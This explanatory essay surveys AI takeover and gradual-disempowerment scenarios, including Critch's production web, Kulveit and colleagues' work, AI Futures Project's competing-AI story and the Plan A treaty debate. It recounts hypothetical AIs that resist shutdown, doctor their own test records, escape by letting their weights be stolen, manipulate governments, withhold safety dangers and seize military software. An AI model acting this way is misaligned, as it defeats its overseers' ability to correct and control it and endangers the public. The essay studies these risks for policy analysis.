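In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch tells four similar stories. In the first, software that assists managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies can make deals faster, and they increasingly trade with one another. Before long, companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can "build almost anything" to form what Critch calls a production web, which needs no input from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

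This is the clearest description of autonomous industry in any of these scenarios. If "almost anything" includes chips, the web would meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency long before anyone died.

The companies still have boards, but their members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only keeping it happy. The courts can't help, because an antitrust case depends on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plentiful goods at very low prices. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the plants are everywhere, well defended, and essential to the supply of basic needs. The companies keep producing until they have used up the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

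In another version, the authorities resist more. Banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies' transactions, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies are buying and why. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow them or become less significant. When people ask their governments to shut down the web of companies, officials find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive.

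The fastest version takes just over a year to reach factories that build other factories in six hours. By then, the software organisations behind the factories have won over the public with free houses, and they give free cars and yachts to homeowners worried about falling house prices.

Critch tells four versions of the story with the same ending to show that the details don't matter much. He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of them, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold one person back. Similarly, shutting down one AI company might achieve very little if the others were still under the same pressure to produce more, and faster. Because Critch wrote all four versions, their shared ending doesn't prove that such an outcome is likely. The argument depends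 on whether real companies and countries would compete as relentlessly as he imagines.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why a government that saw this coming might lose interest in protecting its people. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and these people can refuse. A government that can live on oil revenue instead depends less on its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them.

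AI could put every government in that position. If most tax revenue came from AI companies and machines did most of the work of the police and army, people could still vote, but a government would have much less to fear from ignoring them. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. This can happen if each official and company just responds to ordinary incentives, even if nobody seizes power and the AIs have no secret goals.

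Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live comfortably on shares or state payments while almost all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, or companies stop making the things people need because other products are more profitable. The factories belong to companies and states, and some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Humans gradually stop being needed, one sector after another, without an official date for the change.

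In a later estimate that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s. He expected this to happen through the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. These figures are one researcher's judgement and are not based on a model of industry.

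### A slower schedule for robots

One scenario from early 2025 gives dates for this order of events over the fifteen years to 2040. Software improves almost as quickly as in *AI 2027*, but the robots arrive years later.

| | Software | Robots | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | AI becomes superhuman at coding and mathematics | Clumsy humanoids cost more than $50,000 each | The EU requires human involvement in many company and government tasks |
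| 2029–2031 | OpenAI lets nearly all its staff go | OpenAI delivers 15,000 household robots in 2029 and reaches a rate of a million a year in late 2031 | Office workers keep their jobs but have little to do |
| 2032–2035 | Humans still set the overall strategy, at least formally | Companies ship 40 million humanoids in 2033, and the most advanced factories need no people | An American law reserves household robot services for licensed local owners |
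| 2036–2040 | AIs make practically every decision | Factories spread across deserts and Mars | America and China divide the solar system between them |

In the fifteen-year scenario, robot production probably passes a million a month in 2032, three or four years later than in *AI 2027*. It takes longer because robots have to learn from data that other robots collect in real homes and warehouses, and materials, energy, land and regulations slow the factories down.

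It also differs from most takeover stories in that alignment more or less works. Researchers learn in time how to control what AIs want, and the AIs follow instructions. People still lose control. Owners have no reason to interfere with businesses they stopped understanding years ago, because their wealth is rising. Governments come to treat spending on their own citizens rather like foreign aid, as decent but of no benefit to themselves.

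American politicians try to give ordinary people a stake in the new economy. Under the 2033 law, someone in a small town can borrow money from the government, buy ten plumbing robots and hire them out to the neighbours. He does very little himself, but he is officially a small-business owner, and as a voter he has a reason to oppose switching the robots off, because he would lose his income.

India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks, cut off most foreign trade, and take in people from richer countries who can't cope with the change. In some dictatorships, the rulers no longer need their subjects and treat them appallingly. Most Americans are reasonably well off. There is no open break, and nobody announces that the AIs have become self-sufficient. But American war plans from around 2030 already provide for AIs to replace industrial leaders and defence staff who die in a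 pandemic, so the government is in effect preparing for a milder version of Cotra's test.

Governments could lose political control even with few robots in use. In one ending of *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, a handful of companies control AI so completely by 2029 that even governments can't challenge them.

### Why stopping gets more expensive

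A company that delivers food to shops might keep two pence of every pound it takes. If AI dispatchers and robot warehouses save five pence in the pound, a rival that adopts them can undercut the company until it closes, even if its owners would prefer to keep their staff. Kulveit and colleagues point out that regulation also favours AI, because employers must pay social security contributions and meet minimum wage and safety standards for people but have few comparable obligations for AI. They also expect people to stop training for jobs that AI will soon do, which makes it harder to return to human labour even before those jobs have gone.

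In the first year, the company could switch off the AI and call back its old dispatchers, and deliveries to shops would be disrupted for a week. Ten years later, the dispatchers have retired, the new warehouses have no walkways, and nobody could plan the routes by hand. If every food company has done the same, turning off the AI would leave cities without food within days. Switching it off on a suspicion would now do far more harm than in the first year, though the AI may be no more dangerous.

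Countries face the same pressure as the rivals in *AI 2027*, but for longer. If two economies start out equal, and the cautious one grows 3% a year while the other grows 15%, the faster-growing one is three times as large after ten years. By then the cautious government may be unable to defend itself, even though it can still switch off its machines.

People therefore come to depend on AI before AI can manage without them. The food company's robots might still need human mechanics, and the data centres might still need chips from human-run plants. This gives people less power than it seems to, because withholding that work would cut off their own food. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* hides its intentions for as long as humans could shut it down. In an economy like this one, an AI with bad intentions could rely on people's reluctance to shut it down, even though everybody knows how.

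Governments could still shut down the economy, even if doing so caused great harm. In the spring of 2020, they were frightened enough of COVID-19 to close large parts of their economies within weeks. Suppose that a shutdown would kill 5% of the population, and that carrying on has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Counting only people now alive, carrying on would lead to fewer expected deaths. If the chance of killing everyone is 10%, shutting down would. The harm from a shutdown is therefore a good argument against it only while people think the risk is fairly low or can't agree on it. A government that was certain of extinction would accept almost any losses to prevent it.

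The stories differ on why people fail to intervene. Christiano's educated public never becomes certain of the danger. In the construction-boom story, people have heard so many false alarms that they can no longer recognise a real one. In Critch's story, everyone does become certain, but only once the factories are too well defended to attack. He says little about how the companies acquired those defences while governments were watching.

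### Owners, voters and states

The obvious objection is that people own these companies and make the laws they operate under. People didn't know about Sable, but they can see an automated factory. If they dislike how it affects them, they can tax it, regulate it or close it down.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička develops this objection at length in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He complains that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers while their society slides towards disaster. People have fought back before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

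Jedlička also thinks that people will react to what they expect from AI as well as to what it has done, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by anticipating very advanced AI, possibly before anyone has built it. He doubts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", because Europe's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's grip on the economy could send those places in quite different directions.

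Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some of this. They expect companies that profit from AI to spend part of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which puts pressure on the institutions that ought to restrain the economy. Using one institution to compensate for another's failure can also backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens are no longer poor, but they rely for that income on a government that doesn't need their support.

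Regulation is similarly weak because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that enforce it may lose ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues still recommend compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and higher taxes on AI revenue, but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though they believe people can still intervene today.

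As for owners, they cite the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, and many stayed rich. The example shows that owning the old economy doesn't guarantee control of the new one. It is weaker evidence that the new economy's owners would also lose control.

Not all of Jedlička's examples support his argument. The machine-breakers lost, and he accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also predicts that people whose living depends on AI will form a political bloc to defend it. The governments in Critch's scenario would have to fight these people in a civil war, probably including the man with ten plumbing robots.

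His argument about timing is stronger. People may revolt early, while closing a data centre would still cause inconvenience but not famine. Kulveit and colleagues respond to the threat of revolution mainly by arguing that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could suppress it, but a government would need to have these in place before the revolt began. Their better reply to early resistance is that a country that stopped first would fall behind its international competitors. This assumes that the leading countries can't agree to stop together.

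### What has to be true for this order

This order requires AI to spread through the economy before any single system is capable of taking over. Christiano says that if progress were fast enough, he would expect the same basic problems to arise inside one AI company, and the outcome to be closer to the sudden betrayal he set out to replace. A production web that takes several years to form would come too late if a superintelligence appeared in the first year. The fifteen-year scenario avoids this by assuming that AIs are obedient and that slow experiments hold back their research. Anyone who accepts the recent forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 needs a similar reason to expect an automated economy to come first.

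This scenario also requires machines to replace almost all human workers. If one job in fifty at power stations and chip plants still needed a human, those workers could halt the economy by striking, and governments would still have to listen to them. Earlier technologies took over particular tasks and left people to do others, but Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI could do those other tasks too.

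These scenarios require ordinary people to stay comfortable until the automated economy can run without them. In Critch's scenario people receive pensions and cheap goods, and in the fifteen-year scenario they have undemanding office jobs and plumbing robots. If mass unemployment came several years before the cheap goods, people would have strong reason to revolt while they still ran the power stations.

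The leading countries also have to keep competing. A verified agreement between America and China, like the one in *AI 2040*, would greatly reduce the penalty for slowing down.

Some of these scenarios don't require misaligned AI, which makes the outcome harder to prevent by fixing the AI. But human extinction is also harder to explain without misalignment. An obedient AI would keep people fed if someone with authority over it gave the order, and the expense would be tiny in an economy large enough to cover deserts with factories. By 2040 in the fifteen-year scenario, governments are reluctant to spend even 1% of their resources on people, though that share would probably be enough to keep everyone in material comfort within a few years.

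## Stories in which rivals or governments act first

In most published scenarios, nobody who could stop the AI tries to while it still needs human-run power stations and chip plants. Agent-5's overseers trust it, nobody suspects Sable, and the people in Critch's story are living comfortably on their pensions. The AI Futures Project published two scenarios in 2026 in which somebody acts in time. In one, the US President orders the shutdown of an AI that has no industry of its own, and the AI fights back. In the other, *AI 2040*, two governments slow AI down before any system is strong enough to resist them.

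### Three companies instead of one

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes two deliberate changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 only a month behind. Agent-4 also resists when humans decide to shut it down, which it does not do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

The scenario's author, Steven, also lists smaller changes. Alignment is slightly easier, the American government reacts somewhat more competently, and AI's powers of persuasion and manipulation matter more. He kept the original dates to avoid changing too much at once. He thinks events would go much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast AI improves than on when it starts improving.

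Competition affects the story well before Agent-4 exists, because the companies need revenue and so sell their best models earlier, which shows the public what the models can do. A hospital network asks Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph finds that the model knew about the danger and didn't tell the engineers. After protests in several states, Congress requires AI companies to give their leading models to the Department of Energy for testing and authorises $1.5 billion for research on inspecting and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of computing power it uses for safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris draws on NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned.

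Having more companies makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment, but also that at least one fails. If each of three companies had an independent one-in-three chance of success, there would be a 70% chance of at least one aligned AI and a 96% chance of at least one misaligned AI. Steven is unsure whether the overall effect is good. He says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

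### The shutdown order

As in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 works secretly against OpenBrain from September, but in this story it prepares for the safety team to catch it. Escaping alone would leave it with little computing power, no alibi and no powerful allies, so it decides to let Chinese spies steal a copy of it. At the Chinese company DeepCent, the copy joins forces with the company's own misaligned model, which becomes much more capable as a result and soon takes the name Deep-2.

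As in *AI 2027*, the safety team's memo leaks in October, but here the President can turn to another American AI. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment. In a week they run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already doctored its own records and points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy.

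In the race ending, the committee had similarly uncertain evidence and voted to continue. An order to stop is easier to give when a second company is a month or two behind, because the country doesn't have to give up advanced AI altogether. Stopping still puts America temporarily behind China, and the President responds by transferring most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which devotes 20% of its total to alignment and control.

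### Looking for a host government

DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 as well, in case they sabotage its work, but by then the AI has hidden other copies on computers in several countries. In early November, Agent-4 has no factories, no legal home and little computing power. It publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough chips can run it. Then it contacts leaders in several dozen countries.

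The AI tells other countries' leaders that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It offers to help them keep up with the United States if they run it in their national data centres, and says they can monitor it and shut it down whenever they like. It tells the more corruptible leaders that it could also help them personally.

Agent-4 prefers governments to companies or criminals because governments have more computing power and influence. They also have armies, which would make the data centres harder to attack than the private headquarters that Karnofsky's AIs set up. But this is only partial state capture, because the hosts know they are running a possibly dangerous AI and at first give it only low-stakes tasks.

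America threatens to punish any country that hosts Agent-4, and sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for governments that accept inspections of their data centres. Its closest allies also get limited votes on AI development. Over a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, still refuse the inspections. As tensions rise, many governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and missiles. In countries that don't, it secretly gains access to military software.

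The inspectors have to recognise Agent-4 by a "fingerprint" that it can't easily disguise. Steven marks this as very uncertain, and says governments might need more intrusive checks on what the computers are doing.

### Why the AI settles for a deal

By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have considerable influence over conventional weapons and have helped a few terrorist groups start work on biological ones. They haven't broken into any country's nuclear command system. They estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on getting humans to fight one another.

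In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could wait because its position improved every month. Here the AIs' position is about to get worse, because the United States has far more computing power and will soon make Elara-3 much more capable than either of them. They therefore act openly years before they could do without human industry.

On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 advises them to negotiate, because the AIs behind the threats don't fear retaliation the way human leaders do. America destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further.

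Agent-4 and Deep-2 see that a world war is now unlikely and approach Elara-3 directly. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 the remaining 25% on behalf of America and its allies. Elara-3 reports this to the White House, which agrees. The other governments hear only about an arms-control treaty for AI.

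The bargain is very good for the two misaligned AIs, assuming they value space in proportion to how much of it they get and would divide a conquered universe in the same two-to-one ratio. To Agent-4, a 10% chance of getting a third of the universe is worth about as much as a guaranteed 3%. A promised quarter is worth more if the promise has more than about a 13% chance of being kept. The same threshold applies to Deep-2.

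America's side of the bargain is harder to justify. If America would win a war nine times out of ten, it is giving up three-quarters of space to avoid a 10% risk of defeat. Steven explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths that even a successful war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. That seems reasonable for anyone who cares more about life on Earth than about distant galaxies. But an American government that knew the 10% estimate and was willing to take some risks might have offered much less.

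### A treaty that waits for the chip plants

To enforce the deal, the AIs jointly design Consensus-1, an idea Steven took from *AI 2027*. He tried one ending without it and another in which it served many countries' interests, but had trouble making either work. Consensus-1 must run on most of the world's AI chips, which must be new chips that can't run anything else. The industrial explosion hasn't begun, so the AIs expect making the chips to take nearly a year.

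In the first few months, inspectors need enforcement they can check by eye, so they shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that no one can train a new model. Since only 13% had been serving customers, most of the loss falls on research. The economy is still in disarray, and some people fear it will collapse. Intelligence agencies hunt for undeclared chips, hoping to keep them below 5% of the total.

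The first treaty chips arrive in the spring of 2028. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and the point of no return has probably passed, because most leaders don't know what else Consensus-1 will enforce. Robots become part of daily life in 2029, and the AIs leave for space over the following decades. The AIs get their own industry last, with human permission, after an open break that they couldn't have won.

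Steven also considers it plausible that the treaty would collapse, which he expects would lead to an attempted takeover and a world war. He chose the peaceful branch partly because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo comments that the sequence of upheavals and the grand treaty seem a little too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He thinks America might have kept racing and won, or the crisis might have become a third world war. He accepts, however, that *AI 2027* was wrong to have Agent-4 give in so easily in its slowdown ending.

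Elara-3's alignment is probably the most important of the changed assumptions. Because Elara-3 is aligned, the government has a capable adviser that isn't working for the other side, and that adviser tells the White House about the AIs' offer. If Elara-3 had also been misaligned, the three AIs could have secretly divided everything among themselves, much as the American and Chinese AIs do in the race ending.

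### Plan A starts earlier

In *AI 2040*, governments act before an AI has openly resisted anyone. America and China agree in 2029 to prevent a race, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. AI Futures Project recommends this agreement, called Plan A, but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. The effects that follow in the scenario, including those on industry, are meant as predictions of what would happen if they did.

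According to hardlyworking1's outline in *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure, and then the world pauses training of new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that require companies to publish their algorithms. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that governments could control the hardware because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few plants make them, all in America, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. Sales records and the size of large data centres would help investigators find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. America and China would then move these chips to monitored sites open to each other's auditors.

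From the early 2030s, both countries raise a limit on AI capability at the same pace. They stop in the mid-2030s, when the systems are about as good as the most brilliant humans, and put billions of copies to work on alignment and other problems. Around 2040, if researchers are confident that the AIs are fully aligned, governments let them control things like nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. The AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after, though Alexander says they should wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it's safe.

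### Robots before superintelligence

Industry grows quickly while AI software progress is held back. The AI Futures Project forecasts that world output will grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, and that it would grow even more without negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production. This averages about 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months. The American government pays every citizen a dividend tied to computing power. In Alexander's account, the dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

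Growth this fast could restart the arms race. Alexander calculates that if the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, America's would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. The agreement therefore restricts AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor closely. Unlike the zones in *AI 2027*, these exist mainly to let people monitor what the AI builds.

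So autonomous industry, or something close to it, comes before superintelligence. By the late 2030s the AIs in these zones have billions of robots and might well pass Cotra's test. If they did, people would need some way to stop them other than refusing to work.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A has each country leave its AI hardware where a rival can destroy it. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists this reversibility as one of the plan's four principles, along with buying time, making research public, and spreading advanced AI across many companies and countries.

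In the version that Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes, America puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If China catches America breaking the agreement, it stops sending the messages and destroys America's data centres. America's chip plants and robots are also in zones that China can easily destroy, because otherwise America could soon replace the chips. America has the same power over China's industry.

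Each country also stores about as much computing power as it had before the deal, and a rival couldn't destroy this reserve. The aim is to return the world roughly to its earlier position, without the industry built since then. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi calls this a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter each other's dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage.

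The threat is meant for cheating governments, but it could also help against an AI that turned on its owners. People could still stop the messages or bomb the zones even if the AI no longer needed human workers. Self-sufficiency would then come before the point of no return, an order that is rare in these scenarios. The threat works only while people control the messages and the bombs, and the handover around 2040 would at least partly end that control.

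### Where the racing plans lead

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* summarises them as sabotaging China (Plan B), using some of America's lead to work on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and stopping indefinitely (Plan S). Plans B, C and D all leave some form of race going. AI Futures Project expects humans to lose control if the race continues, and doubts that the leader will be far enough ahead to slow down much on its own. Too small a lead would be a particular problem for Plan C, which relies on using that lead for safety.

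Solving alignment wouldn't make the racing plans safe either, because the few people who control the first superintelligences could use them to take over. The physical consequences could also follow quickly. Alexander contrasts a world where nanobots are eating the solar system in 2033 with one that slows down and has cures for cancer in 2035.

Plan S would postpone most of the new industry along with the AI. But a secret project with a moderate number of chips would matter more if nobody else had chips than if the world were full of monitored data centres.

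### The problem of stored-up growth

Forethought agrees that the world will need to slow AI down at some point, but worries that Plan A holds back software while people keep making chips. Under Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project itself estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a breakdown of the agreement would be more dangerous the longer it had lasted.

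| Year of breakdown | Computing power compared with 2030 | An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | Takes about two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | Takes less than a day |

A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong disputes these times. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips won't produce the result any sooner, which makes a one-day explosion hard to believe. But even a tenfold speedup would reduce a year to about five weeks, which isn't long for two governments to detect a violation, argue about it and act.

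How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could add little to the risk. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10%, building so many chips could make the future considerably more dangerous.

Forethought doubts that inspectors could reliably notice cheating within a few days, especially if the cheater had millions of expert-level AIs looking for ways around them. The cheater might also send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its best model elsewhere before losing them. But Forethought's greatest concern is that the other government might not attack. The expectation of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would here discourage the victim from enforcing the treaty, because the cheater would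 destroy the victim's data centres in return. By the late 2030s, such an exchange would destroy most of both countries' physical economies. The threat to attack therefore becomes less believable as the zones grow, for much the same reason that people in Christiano's and Critch's stories find it harder to switch off the machines.

Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also put AIs in charge of the main safeguard against AI, years before the planned handover.

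Forethought leans towards reversing the plan, by banning new chip plants and letting software improve slowly on existing hardware. Governments could add chips later, but would find it very hard to give up chips and factories they had already built. Reversing the plan would probably delay autonomous industry too, so AIs would depend on people for longer. But hidden projects could steal better software more easily than better hardware, and smaller models might have to reason in ways that people can't read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer.

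### Who decides that someone has cheated?

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan says a lot about monitoring chips but almost nothing about settling disagreements. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

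In a reply to the essay, AI Futures Project says that it debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. It thinks even the loose arrangement would be a large improvement on the present. The critic answers that without such a procedure leaders might refuse to sign, because signing would put their economy at a rival's mercy. A dangerous AI project might be harder to confirm than a nuclear launch, which radar can detect, because the evidence might be the opinions of experts who disagree. Either government could also use the threat for other purposes. If China relied less on AI chips than America did, it might gain from destroying everyone's chips.

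This objection is serious even for readers who share AI Futures Project's view of the danger, because even an effective treaty is no help if its terms keep countries from signing it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders, technology and relative power change. The parties would also have to trust each other's initial declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment.

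China's motives are also uncertain. Alexander expects it to welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. The critic puts America's lead in AI models at about eight months and says China already leads in robots, batteries, power plants and many other industrial products. Its leaders may therefore see no need for such an intrusive deal. AI Futures Project replies that whichever country is behind will want a deal more. Even if that is so, both countries would have to want the treaty at the same time. America would give up most of its advantage in computing power, going from ten times as much as China to less than twice as much by 2040. Forethought fears that China could win if the agreement then broke down, perhaps leaving one dictator in charge of the world.

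The critic also worries that governments could see almost everything people do with AI, because nearly all AI use would pass through monitored data centres. AI Futures Project answers that surveillance would be worse under the racing plans, and that Plan A would still work reasonably well if much more AI use were private.

### Hidden chips

Secret projects limit how long Plan A can last. AI Futures Project estimates that a country using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its team members had different intuitions about this and remain very uncertain.

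Smuggling is one way investigators could lose track of hardware. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. The Chinese government would have more reason to help find such chips if it had signed a treaty, but it would also know best where to hide them.

A secret project might need fewer chips than expected if it discovered a much better kind of AI. One reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is that sudden breakthroughs using little computing power have been rare, and would be a special concern only if Plan A made them more likely. Plan A might do so, because it requires companies to publish even the algorithms that governments then ban, and a hidden laboratory could use all of them at once.

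Two members of the *AI 2040* team have since worked on a less ambitious form of verification, in which companies record how they use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example in which a slowdown cuts the share of compute used to improve AI from 66% to 20%. They say their basic method couldn't reliably verify this cut if companies tried hard to cheat, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. The audits would cover only the chips that companies declared.

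## How fast industry could grow and run without people

The scenarios differ by several years on when robot production reaches a million a month. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, it does so at the end of 2028, a year after the first superintelligence. In the fifteen-year scenario, it probably passes that rate in 2032, although AI is superhuman at coding by 2028. An AI that still needs human-run power stations and chip plants has to stay trusted, hidden or indispensable throughout the extra years.

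Several researchers have estimated how fast an industry of robots could grow once robots can do all the work, and most arrive at a doubling time of about a year. Careful estimates of when robots will be able to do all the work differ by decades.

### The case in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the robot economy in the special economic zones would double about once a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it can trade with everyone else. They start from the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks and redirected raw materials and transport to match. In the scenario, superintelligences manage a similar conversion. Existing factories switch to making robots, and the robots help build more efficient factories, which then make better robots. Once the robot economy is as large as the human one, it can no longer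 rely on the human economy's surplus, so the factories build up large stocks of mining equipment and solar panels beforehand.

To estimate how fast industry could grow, they compare the doubling times of several things. The world economy doubles about every twenty years, and the fastest-developing countries have doubled theirs in less than ten. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so perhaps a fully robotic economy could reproduce itself in that time. Many plants and insects double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. At the extreme, they imagine an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. The story uses only the slower end of this range. In it, growth speeds up about thirtyfold over a few years, which would shorten a twenty-year doubling time to about eight months.

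The car factory comparison is weaker than it looks, because a car factory makes cars, not car factories. It also buys steel, glass and electronics from other plants, and the comparison leaves out the weight of those plants. A tonne of chipmaking machinery also takes far more work to make than a tonne of car. On the other hand, nobody designed today's car factories to copy themselves quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't claim much precision, and compare making their estimate to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would need to produce its own weight in cars.

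### Forethought's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar address the same problem more systematically in *The industrial explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They divide industrial growth into three stages.

In the earliest stage, people still do the physical work and AI directs them, watching and advising each worker through phones and cameras. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better workers would double it, better-run companies would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. One reader pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce couldn't double quickly. Without that doubling, the gain is about sixfold. Another reader objected that the best workers may be much further ahead of the average than Davidson and Hadshar assume, which would make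 the gain larger.

The tenfold gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. It also leaves the AI at least as dependent on people as before. Further growth has to come from the second stage, autonomous factories, in which machines build machines that can build more machines. The last stage is nanotechnology, which the AI in Yudkowsky's story reaches without going through the first two.

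Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time of autonomous factories in two ways. One compares the value American manufacturing adds each year with the value of its buildings and equipment. In 2022 the first was about half the second, so factories that made only more factories would need about two years to double. Very capable AI managers might make that two to four times faster, but the difficulty of building complex plants quickly would slow it down. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

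The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and matches a very productive American labourer would do about $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover its cost in five months. But that cost assumes the factory already exists, and a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks, at enormous expense. After adjusting for this and for cheaper AI labour in construction, they again get a doubling time of about a year, though they trust this method less. Elsewhere in the appendix they write that the initial doubling time is likely to be "on the order of a few years", so one year is at the fast end of what they consider likely. For comparison, the number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have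 each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

They expect growth to speed up with experience, because production costs fall as factories make more of something. They guess that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The robot population would then grow about 500-fold in a little over five years, instead of the nine it would take at a constant rate. The shortest possible doubling time might be days or weeks, since fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

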